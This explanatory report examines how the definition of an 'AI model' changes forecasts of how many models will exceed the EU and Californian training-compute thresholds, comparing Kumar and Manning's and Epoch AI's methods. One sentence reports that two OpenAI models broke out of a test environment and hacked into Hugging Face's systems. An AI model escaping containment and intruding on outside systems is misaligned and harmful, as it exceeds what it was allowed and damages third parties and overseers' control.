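# How the definition of an AI model changes forecasts of the number of frontier models

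## What a count of AI models measures and who uses it

A forecast of AI model counts is an estimate of how many AI models will have passed a given amount of training computation by a given date. Governments use these forecasts because several laws attach duties to models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in SB 53, a Californian law on developers of the most advanced models. Two research groups published forecasts in the spring of 2025, and both count "models", a word with no settled meaning in the industry or in law. If a company trains one large network and sells four versions of it, it has made one model or four depending on the definition, and the forecast changes accordingly.

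### Training compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication.

FLOP measure an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI data centres. Its rated speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so running it for a week yields about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 1,000 such processors a year. A real training run would need more processors, because chips in training runs work well below their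 rated speed.

The European and Californian thresholds are one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, apart. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, assuming a low rental price for the chips and leaving out staff and experiments. They also report that the compute used to train leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, a pace at which the largest runs grow by an order of magnitude about every 20 months. If that pace continues, a threshold that only the world's most expensive model can reach will be within reach of many developers a few years later.

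### How developers make a model

In the first stage, the pre-training run, a language model learns from an enormous body of text. This produces the base model, which has broad abilities but does not yet behave like the assistant that people use. Post-training comes next, and today much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for successful outputs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes post-training as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and harmless assistants. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

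A single base model can have dozens of variants. A developer can post-train it once as a quick chat assistant and again as a slower model that reasons at length, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. The developer can also use distillation, which means training another, usually smaller, model on the outputs of a large one. The smaller model's ability then comes partly from computation that went into the large model. Developers also update models after release, sometimes without changing the name, and other companies (downstream modifiers) train released models further for their own purposes. Nothing in the engineering marks the point at which a variant becomes a new model.

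The boundary between a model and the product built around it is also blurred. The public normally uses a product in which ordinary software surrounds the model and connects it to other tools. Heim and Koessler note that there is no common distinction between a "model" and a "system", and they asked regulators to supply one.

For some years, a count of models could reasonably ignore post-training, because pre-training used far more compute. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, usually took around 1% of the compute of pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. These figures are now dated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that AI capabilities began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading laboratories began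 to focus more on reinforcement learning. The more of a model's ability comes from post-training, the harder it is to treat variants as copies of their base model.

### Why laws use compute thresholds

Lawmakers concerned about the most capable models need a way to identify them, preferably before they cause harm. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available measure for a first selection. Performance has improved fairly regularly with more compute, so compute is an indicator of capability and, indirectly, of risk. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. An outside party such as a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design. Deliberately using less compute generally makes the model worse, which discourages evasion. And since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts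 small firms and universities.

Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's error on its training task, that error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter for which models a regulator is told about and which ones a developer must examine closely. The choice of safety measures should then depend on the results of that examination.

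The AI Act works broadly in this way. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and presumes that those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk. The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. Each model above the threshold therefore creates work for both the provider and the Commission, and a claim for exemption adds to that work.

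### Why regulators want a count

Kumar and Manning (2025) warn in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that a government which underestimates the number of models above its threshold may build too little capacity to enforce its rules, or may burden far more companies than it intended. The forecasters have had at least one government audience from the start, since an official of the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave input throughout the work on Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Both published forecasts are based on the dataset of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

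Regulatory capacity is now a practical question in Europe, where the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and propose fines on 2 August 2026. The team that evaluates models had 36 people at the time (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's own figures are over 40 people in the AI safety unit and more than 140 in the whole office (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Eight think tanks have asked for a team of 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, 2026, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*).

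Whether 160 is a sensible number depends heavily on how many models there will be. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the Act covered all of them, a team of 36 would have four or five models per person, but Kumar and Manning say plainly that a model's inclusion in the forecast does not mean the Act covers it. The load could be several times greater if each variant of each model needed its own file.

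Heim and Koessler thought it would also be "extremely burdensome" for developers to measure and evaluate every fine-tuned version afresh, and they expected such a rule to cover many more companies. Falling computing prices would also bring in more companies, even if the rule stayed the same. They cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years for the chips used in AI. At that pace, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost after seven years what a 10^25 FLOP run costs at the outset, so a threshold meant for the richest laboratories would reach firms with a tenth of the budget.

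A count is also relevant to deciding when to move the threshold. Epoch AI suggests that a regulator could cope with the growth it projects by expanding or by letting the threshold rise as technology advances. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. Heim and Koessler point out that the same improvements let more developers, including smaller ones, build capable models, which is an argument for raising the threshold. They describe this as a possible dilemma for regulators, and it has no purely technical answer.

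In December 2026, Anthropic publicly made the case for lowering the threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish argued that a rule based on 10^26 FLOP alone can miss capable models. In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he said that such a rule had left this incident outside the scope of regulation. Anthropic has an interest in where the threshold is set, but it expects the lower one to cover more of its own models than its rivals',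 because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

Kumar and Manning give a rough idea of how much such a change would add to a regulator's list. In April 2025, estimates put 2 publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25, so lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would have made the count about fifteen times larger.

### The choices behind a count

Epoch AI writes in its conclusion, "The number of AI models depends on the definition of an AI model." It adds that the right definition is still debated and that its own may differ from those of regulators.

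The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained a model called V3, then post-trained it into a second model, R1, which reasons through a problem before answering. Epoch AI counts the pair as one model because only one large training run took place. That count suits an analyst who wants to know how many such runs the world's data centres will support. An official who has to find out what each released model can do would count two, since R1 has abilities that V3 lacked and that tests of V3 would not have revealed. Both counts are valid, but they use different rules for when two trained artefacts are one model. The Commission's guidelines use another rule, under which a modified model becomes distinct once the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

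A second choice is which models to include in the dataset. Epoch AI projects the number of notable models, which meet criteria such as many citations, high training cost, wide use or record performance. A model must also be publicly known, so the dataset excludes models that companies keep secret and adds many others late. The notability filter removes few models near the frontier, since the largest are nearly always notable, but it removes many smaller ones. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 counted as notable and only 84 also had a specific compute estimate. A law can filter models differently. The AI Act applies only to general-purpose models, and Kumar and Manning found it unclear whether image and video generators qualify.

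Definitions also differ on which computation to count. Heim and Koessler recommend measuring the pre-training run alone. A recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage that precedes the binding articles) refers to cumulative training compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training stays below 10^26 on the first measure and passes it on the second. Even a developer's own figure is ambiguous unless the developer defines what it includes. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) had to use a separate clarification by McCandlish to establish that Anthropic's figure included post-training. Most developers publish no figure, for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it.

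Instead of using a fixed threshold, a regulator could cover every model within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date, so that the threshold rises with the frontier. In their median forecast, Kumar and Manning expect a rule of this kind to capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the yearly number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. But a model could then drop out of scope without becoming any safer, because someone else trained a bigger one.

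A worldwide count can overstate or understate the number of models relevant to the EU's AI Act. It includes models released only in China, to which European law would not apply, and it may include models that were on the European market before the relevant duties began in August 2025. It leaves out downstream modifiers, some of whom may have duties of their own. Kumar and Manning list these corrections but do not quantify them, and they decline to say whether their forecast is too high or too low for the purposes of the Act.

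The last choice is between a running total and a yearly figure. Epoch AI's median projection is about 80 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2028 and over 200 by 2030, an average of at least 60 new models a year. The yearly figure better predicts how many notifications and first evaluations a regulator will receive. Incident reports and security duties continue for as long as a model is in use, so they depend on the number of models still in use. A running total of releases also includes any models that developers have withdrawn.

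## Building a baseline forecast

Kumar and Manning published their forecast in April 2025, and Epoch AI followed about a month later. Both start from the growth in computation but derive the number of models differently. Kumar and Manning estimate the total training compute developers will use in a year, then calculate how many models they could train with it. Epoch AI instead estimates how many models will come out in a year and what share of them will be large. No newer forecast of model counts appears to have replaced these two, so they serve as the baseline here.

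### Kumar and Manning: dividing a compute budget

Kumar and Manning assume that the total computation used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. Only part of it is used to train models that developers release, and the rest goes to experiments and to running existing models for customers. Multiplying each year's total by the share used to train released models gives the computation available for training them that year.

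The baseline forecast divides this budget among models of different sizes using the rule A(m) = m^k. Here m is a model's training compute as a fraction of that of the year's largest model, and A(m) is the share of the budget that goes to models of size m or smaller. The exponent k varies between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models between a tenth of the largest model's size and its full size receive 90% of the budget, models between a hundredth and a tenth receive 9%, and smaller models receive the remaining 1%.

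The rule gives only relative sizes. Converting them to FLOP requires the size of the largest model, which Kumar and Manning assume takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training budget. They then draw model sizes at random within each band, subtracting each one from the band's compute until none is left, and count the models above the threshold. They repeat the procedure with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a range of results.

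In a toy example from their paper, raising the largest model's share of the training budget from 5% to 50% cuts the number of models near the top by a factor of ten. Suppose the budget is 10^30 FLOP and k is 1, so the top band receives 9 × 10^29 FLOP. If the largest model takes 5% of the budget, its size is 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and the top band runs from 5 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^28. The geometric mean of that range is about 1.6 × 10^28, so the band contains about 9 × 10^29 / 1.6 × 10^28 ≈ 56 models. If the largest model takes 50% instead, every size in the band is ten times greater, and the same compute is enough for only 5 or 6 models.

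The exponent k determines how the number of models changes from one band to the next. When k is 1, each band receives a tenth as much compute as the band above it, but its models are also a tenth the size, so every band contains the same number of models. The number of models above a fixed threshold is then roughly the number per band multiplied by the number of bands between the threshold and the largest model. When k is 0.9, each band holds about 26% more models than the band above it, and when k is 1.1, about 21% fewer.

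This makes it possible to approximate the forecast by hand. The table below assumes 15 models in each band, a largest model of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and growth of 4.1-fold a year. The starting size is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. The figures are illustrative, not Kumar and Manning's own yearly results.

| Year | Largest model (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
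|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 25 | 10 |
| 2026 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 34 | 19 |
| 2027 | 7.7 × 10^27 | 43 | 28 |
| 2028 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 53 | 38 |
| Total | | 155 | 95 |

About 20 models had passed 10^25 FLOP before 2025, which brings the first total to around 175. Kumar and Manning's full calculation gives a median of 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, their 90% interval is 45 to 148, and the hand calculation falls near the middle.

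The table also shows why Kumar and Manning find that the number of new models above a fixed threshold rises each year. The largest model grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 0.6 of an order of magnitude, which widens the range above the threshold. At 15 models per band, about nine more new models exceed the threshold each year than the year before. A regulator with a fixed threshold would see its workload grow even if the industry released the same number of models every year.

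### Thresholds relative to the largest model

A threshold that follows the largest training run avoids this problem. A rule that covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run to date always covers just the top band. The number of models in that band barely changes as long as the largest run keeps growing and uses a similar share of the budget, which is why Kumar and Manning's median for such a rule stays at 14 to 16 models a year. In the toy arithmetic, the top band has 15 models when the largest model uses about a fifth of the budget.

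Whether the number of models covered by the rule stays steady therefore depends on how concentrated compute is. If one company pulled far ahead, many competitors would drop out of the top band and the rule would cover fewer models. It would cover more if several companies caught up with the leader.

One input to Epoch AI's forecast is the same quantity, the number of notable models with more than 10% of the compute of the largest run so far. In the median scenario, this number grows by 11% a year and reaches 11 in 2030, which implies about 6 or 7 models in 2025 and 9 in 2028, roughly half of Kumar and Manning's figure. A regulator choosing a relative threshold should probably plan for 5 to 20 models a year rather than 14 to 16, which is only the range of the yearly medians.

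### Epoch AI: starting from a number of models

Epoch AI's method has six inputs. Three determine the size of the largest training run each year: how much its computing hardware costs, how much computation a dollar of hardware delivers, and how long the run lasts.

Epoch AI's starting values imply a training run close to the estimated size of Grok-3, the largest known model at the time. Epoch AI begins with about $3 billion of hardware at the start of 2025. Its reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which costs between $24,000 and $48,000 including the server and networking. At about $34,000 each, $3 billion buys about 88,000 chips. If each chip delivers 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, about half its rated speed, a 100-day run uses about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

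The three inputs then grow. Investment has risen about threefold a year, computation per dollar rises about 1.3-fold, and training runs lengthen by about 13% a year at first. Together they give roughly 4.4-fold growth a year, near the historical 4.6-fold growth in training compute that Epoch AI wants its forecast to continue. But threefold growth from $3 billion would bring investment to more than $700 billion after five years, while the median scenario has $200 billion in 2030. Part of this gap comes from a late correction, described below. The count of models above 10^26 FLOP is not very sensitive to investment, so the gap matters less than it seems to.

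The other three inputs describe the models themselves. Epoch AI projects the total number of notable models per year and the number near the largest run. It bases the third input, the distribution of compute across all models, on models from 2010 to 2024. It expresses each past model's compute as a fraction of the largest run, after adjusting for the growth of compute over time. Most models are far below the frontier, and a few are close to it. Epoch AI then adjusts the distribution so that the projected number of models falls in the top order of magnitude. It draws one sample for each model it expects that year and counts the samples above the threshold.

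The total number of models is the most uncertain of these. The yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate has grown 18% a year since 2010, and the median scenario continues that growth. But the number has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI attributes most of the fall to late reporting, because a small model may need years to collect the citations that make it notable, and leading developers now publish fewer details. The decline began even earlier in an older copy of the dataset, which supports this explanation. However, a straight line fits the data from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than an exponential, which fits better only when the data go back to 2000. Epoch AI uses the straight line in its conservative scenario. In its aggressive scenario, it assumes that the whole decline is a reporting effect and continues the 25% yearly growth from before 2021.

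The scenarios differ in three inputs, as the table shows.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

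In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors. Developers finish the data centres already under construction, but spending then levels off and only one or two companies can afford the largest training runs. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy, and many developers stay close to the frontier. Epoch AI regards both as plausible extremes. They do not form a probability interval, so the range from 61 to 528 is not comparable with Kumar and Manning's 90% interval.

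The scenarios also rely partly on judgement. In March 2025, 13 Epoch AI staff members forecast the investment in the largest training run and the number of models near it, and the chosen trajectories pass roughly through the average of these forecasts. For the aggressive scenario, Epoch AI set the share of models near the frontier at 18%, mainly to agree with an earlier staff forecast.

The median count of models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 at the start of 2027 and 80 at the start of 2028. The count rises by more each year, but its growth rate falls: it triples in 2026 and grows by about 70% a year from 2028 to 2030. The first models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year after the first above 10^26 FLOP, and their count still passes 100 by 2030. The scenarios differ more clearly at higher thresholds. The first model above 10^28 FLOP arrives in 2027 in the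 aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

Kumar and Manning's interval of 45 to 148 is for the end of 2028, halfway between the dates of Epoch AI's two figures, 80 for the start of 2028 and 235 for the start of 2030. If Epoch AI's median grew at a steady percentage rate between those dates, it would be near 140 at the end of 2028. That is inside Kumar and Manning's interval but close to its upper end, even though Epoch AI has fewer models near the largest run.

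From the start of 2028 to the start of 2030, Epoch AI's median scenario adds about 155 models above 10^26 FLOP. Only about 20 of them would be within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the other 135 would be one or more orders of magnitude below it. Kumar and Manning's rule spreads models almost evenly over the bands, whereas the pattern Epoch AI uses puts many more in the lower ones. The two forecasts would therefore diverge further as the frontier moves away from the threshold.

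### Which inputs matter most

Epoch AI tested its forecast by moving one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and recording the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. The number of models near the largest run has a very large effect on the 2025 count, because 10^26 FLOP was close to the frontier that year and only models near the frontier could pass it. By 2030 this input hardly matters, because in most scenarios the largest run is so far above the threshold that most of the models counted use far less compute than the largest run.

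The total number of models becomes more important over the same period. Epoch AI expects the average notable model to use about 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If the number of notable models with compute estimates grows 18% a year from Epoch's extrapolated figure of 61 in 2025, there would be about 440 from 2025 to 2029. The median forecast of 235 models is more than half of that total. At that stage, faster growth in compute can add only the remaining models, while a larger total raises the count directly.

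The shape of the compute distribution has varied considerably from year to year, and using the 2017 pattern instead of the 2010 one can change the predicted count by up to a factor of two. Epoch AI kept the distribution the same in all three scenarios because it is harder to interpret than a sum of money. The differences between the scenarios therefore leave out one of the larger sources of uncertainty, though the 80% confidence intervals around each scenario include it.

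Hardware efficiency and the length of training runs make little difference to the forecast. Uncertainty about them spans a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030. Even investment matters less than the number of models or the distribution.

The hand calculation above also suggests that disagreements about the pace of scaling, which receive most of the attention in this field, change the count above a low threshold much less than disagreements about how many models there are. Estimates of the growth in compute vary with the period and the models they include. Our World in Data, which publishes charts of Epoch AI's data, gives 4.3-fold a year for notable models since 2010, while Epoch AI gives about fivefold for the leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. Over three years, fivefold growth makes the largest run 125 times bigger, and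 4.1-fold growth makes it 69 times bigger. The difference is about a quarter of an order of magnitude, or roughly four more models in the third year.

### Where the definition enters

The definition of a model affects both forecasts through the data that the forecasters use to set the inputs, rather than as a separate input.

| Forecast | Input | Dependence on a count of models |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | Total AI compute and its growth | None |
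| Kumar and Manning | Share that trains released models | Indirect, through what counts as training and as a release |
| Kumar and Manning | Exponent k in the allocation rule | Indirect, through the size of each model |
| Kumar and Manning | Largest model's share of the budget | Indirect, through the size of the largest model |
| Epoch AI | Investment in the largest run | None |
| Epoch AI | Computation per dollar of hardware | None |
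| Epoch AI | Length of the largest run | None |
| Epoch AI | Total number of models per year | Direct |
| Epoch AI | Number of models near the largest run | Direct |
| Epoch AI | Distribution of compute over models | Indirect, with one entry for each model |

The three inputs with the most influence on Epoch AI's forecast all depend on what counts as a model. Two are counts, and the third, the distribution, comes from a list with one entry per model. The list includes only notable models and gives a base model and its post-trained variants a single entry. A different rule would change all three inputs together. For example, Epoch AI's dataset had 70 notable base models for 2023, but only 44 had a known amount of training compute. Projecting the larger group forward gives 88 models in 2025 instead of 61. The gap narrows by 2030, to 155 models instead of 140, because the larger group has grown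 more slowly.

Kumar and Manning's forecast has no such input. They divide a budget by the average size of a model, so the definition of a model affects their count by changing that average. If the definition combines two entries in the data into one, the average model is larger and the same budget produces fewer models.

Their method also has trouble with variants. Suppose a developer post-trains one base model into five products, and a law counts each product with all the compute behind it, including the pre-training run. The method would then deduct the pre-training run from the compute budget five times, although the developer did the run only once. The budget would run out too early and the forecast would be too low, even though the legal definition should raise it. Epoch AI's method can handle this more easily, since a forecaster can add variants to the number of models without allocating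 more compute.

### Tests against past data and physical limits

Epoch AI tested its approach on past data by leaving out the most recent years. Using data up to 2022, it predicted how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024, and was off by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, before the first large language models such as GPT-3, the average error for 2024 rose to 8.5 models. Epoch AI concludes that its projections to 2030 are "in the right ballpark".

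The test is encouraging but limited. It checked a simpler version of the method, which extended past growth in training compute instead of deriving it from investment and hardware. Few models were above the highest thresholds in 2024, so an error of 5 models could be large in percentage terms. The predictions and outcomes also came from the same dataset, so a good score shows that the number of notable models grew regularly under Epoch AI's own definition. A count under a legal definition could have grown differently.

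Epoch AI also ran a physical check on its forecast by adding up the compute for every model and calculating how much electricity it would require. In the median scenario, the largest model takes about a fifth of the total compute, which is close to the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning assume.

The first version of the scenarios required too much power for training in 2030. Epoch AI had assumed that the hardware for the largest run would cost roughly $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, and it cut these figures to roughly $200 billion and $1 trillion. Training in the median scenario now needs about 50 gigawatts in 2030, half of the roughly 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI expects all AI data centres to have. The aggressive scenario still needs 700 gigawatts, about as much as the highest outside forecast for all AI, which Epoch AI calls plausible but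 unlikely. The aggressive scenario's figure of 528 models is therefore an extreme case and a poor basis for planning.

### What has happened since 2025

In mid-2025, Epoch AI still estimated that only two public models exceeded 10^26 FLOP: Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but marked that estimate as speculative. Eight more models had to appear within about half a year to reach the median forecast of 10 by the start of 2026.

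Since then, the largest known run has grown much more slowly than the forecasters assumed. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate as of December 2026 is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. That is only twice the estimate for Grok-3, which came out 19 months earlier. If the largest run had grown 4.6-fold a year, it would have passed 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September. But about half of Epoch AI's notable models have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading models, so a larger run may be missing from the data.

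Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP makes it harder to assume that the missing models are all very large. According to IT之家, McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. Vladimir Nesov, for example, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 series. In a comment on backslashN's post, he now estimates that several Opus models used less than 10^26, but notes that, given the disclosure, Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

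An error like this affects the count more than a slower frontier does. In the hand calculation, reducing the largest run in 2026 from 1.9 × 10^27 to 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP removes between four and five models from that year's total above 10^26. If a leading developer can produce frontier models below the threshold, most of its releases drop out of the count, and other developers' releases may too as they adopt similar methods. In Epoch AI's sensitivity test, the count depended most on the number of models near the frontier in these early years. The evidence so far suggests that the median forecast of 30 models by the start of 2027 is more likely too high than too low, at least for models with a known or credible compute figure.

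Neither method has an input for better algorithms. Epoch AI left them out because estimates of their pace range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year and because they could raise or lower investment. If AI's abilities stop improving beyond some amount of compute, better algorithms bring that point closer, and investors should lose interest sooner. If there is no such limit, each new generation of models becomes more valuable, and investment should rise. McCandlish expects AI systems to do more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress without much larger training runs. The number of capable models would then grow faster than the number above a fixed compute threshold.

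The assumption about total compute has held up better. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a dollar also buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year, their compute is growing about 5.2-fold and 3.9-fold a year. Kumar and Manning's figure of 4.1 lies between the two. But much of that growth may be going to serving customers, which would help explain why the largest known training run only doubles while spending grows this fast. Kumar and Manning's forecast has a separate input for the share of compute that trains released models, and a fall in that share would lower the count.

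Growth at this pace may also be difficult to sustain until 2028. In the same listing, overall computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year. The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the total for a while because they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI estimates in a separate analysis. But a group that started with 40% of the total and increased its compute 4.1-fold a year would need all of it after about two years, and its compute could then grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

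Companies might also slow down on purpose. Kaplan discusses a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for laboratories to agree on limits for their models and not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based on pre-training loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text and improves with more compute or better algorithms. According to Nesov's comment, Anthropic has already postponed one large pre-training run to January 2027. Epoch AI's forecast does not account for regulation that reduces the number of models above a threshold, and an agreement of this kind would hold back the largest runs first. Developers could still release many models just below the limit, so the number of models above 10^25 FLOP might keep rising even if the number at the frontier did not.

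## Listing the models already released

The database behind both forecasts had 3,731 entries in November 2026, according to *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to its fields. Of these, 1,128 counted as notable models and 1,429 had a figure for training compute. Epoch AI's forecast projects the number of models that meet both conditions, so it leaves out most of the database.

### How a model gets onto the list

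*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes how Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Its researchers checked the top of benchmark leaderboards, because the models trained with the most compute usually score best. They also went through the Hugging Face models that had at least 1 billion parameters and more than 100 downloads. Then they searched in 15 languages other than English, and found many large models they had not known about by searching in Chinese. By April 2024 they had found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be above it.

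An automated search for new releases now runs every week. Epoch AI aims to add major models within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months.

To enter the database, a model needs only reliable documentation that someone trained it. Notability is harder to achieve. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists the criteria, of which a model must meet at least one:

- more than 5,000 citations
- more than one million monthly users
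- the best performance of its time on a recognised test
- historical significance
- a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the costliest model to date, whichever is higher

Staff can also add a model that they consider equally important.

The citation rule was looser in 2024, when Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* required 1,000 citations. A paper that collects 1,000 citations a year would have qualified after one year under the old rule but needs five years under the new one. The change lowers the counts for recent years until more papers reach the threshold. It mainly affects academic models, since large commercial ones qualify by cost.

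Some models are missing from the list because outsiders cannot find out enough about them. Rahman and colleagues mention security software such as Darktrace and McAfee, whose makers reveal few technical details. The researchers also could not tell how much compute ByteDance had used for Tako, a chatbot in TikTok, and they do not know how many large models developers have kept secret.

### Where the entry rules change the count

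Epoch AI's count for May 2025 includes 324 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Counting only notable models leaves 156, and also requiring a compute estimate leaves 84.

The cost criterion largely explains why the notability requirement excludes so few models near the frontier. If two developers pay similar prices, a model trained with 1% of the largest run's compute costs about 1% as much, which is enough to qualify as notable. Nearly every model within two orders of magnitude of the largest run therefore qualifies. Such models also tend to set performance records and attract press coverage. But a 10^23 FLOP run cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars in 2024. Many companies and universities could afford one, and few of these models would break a record or attract a million users.

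The cost line rises as the largest training run grows. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-6 Astra was trained with 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the line at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold of 10^25. Once a run passes 10^27 FLOP, a model can exceed the European threshold and still fail the cost test. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first run above 10^28 FLOP happens in 2028, after which even models just over 10^26 FLOP could fail the test.

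The forecast for 2030 probably omits many models for this reason. The median inputs imply a largest run of between 10^29 and 2 × 10^29 FLOP that year, about three orders of magnitude above the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI warns that at that distance its projection could be too low by a factor of four or more. Multiplying the median forecast of 235 models by four gives more than 900. That is probably too many, because a 10^26 FLOP run would still cost about $10 million in 2030 at the rate of price decline that Heim and Koessler cite. Far fewer organisations can spend $10 million on a model than can spend a few hundred thousand dollars.

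Requiring a compute estimate has a different effect because it also removes frontier models, whose developers are the most secretive. For 2023, it removed 26 of the 70 notable base models, or 37%. Epoch AI's extrapolations imply that 69% of notable models had an estimate in 2025 and that 90% will have one in 2030, which seems optimistic given that leading developers are disclosing less.

### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

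Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three main methods for estimating the training compute of models without a published figure. The most reliable is to count operations. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. During training, each token takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model and about four more on the way back, when the computer works out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

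Meta's Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The second method multiplies the chips' rated speed by the training time and by the share of that speed they achieve. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours, with each chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% of that speed, the result is 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, within 10% of the first estimate.

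Many developers of leading models disclose neither set of numbers. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to compute and finds the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested this by hiding the true training compute of several models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. A Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25. No model in the test that was above the threshold was estimated to be below it.

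Errors in the estimates tend to inflate a count even when they are as often too low as too high, because there are usually more models just below a high threshold than just above it. Suppose 30 models are slightly below the threshold and 15 slightly above, and the estimates put a fifth of each group on the wrong side. The count would be 18 instead of 15, because it would wrongly include six models and omit three.

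The benchmark method also assumes that developers get similar performance from the same amount of compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, gives Grok 4 as a counterexample. xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. An estimate of its training compute based on its scores would therefore have been too low. The method would overestimate the compute of a model with unusually good algorithms.

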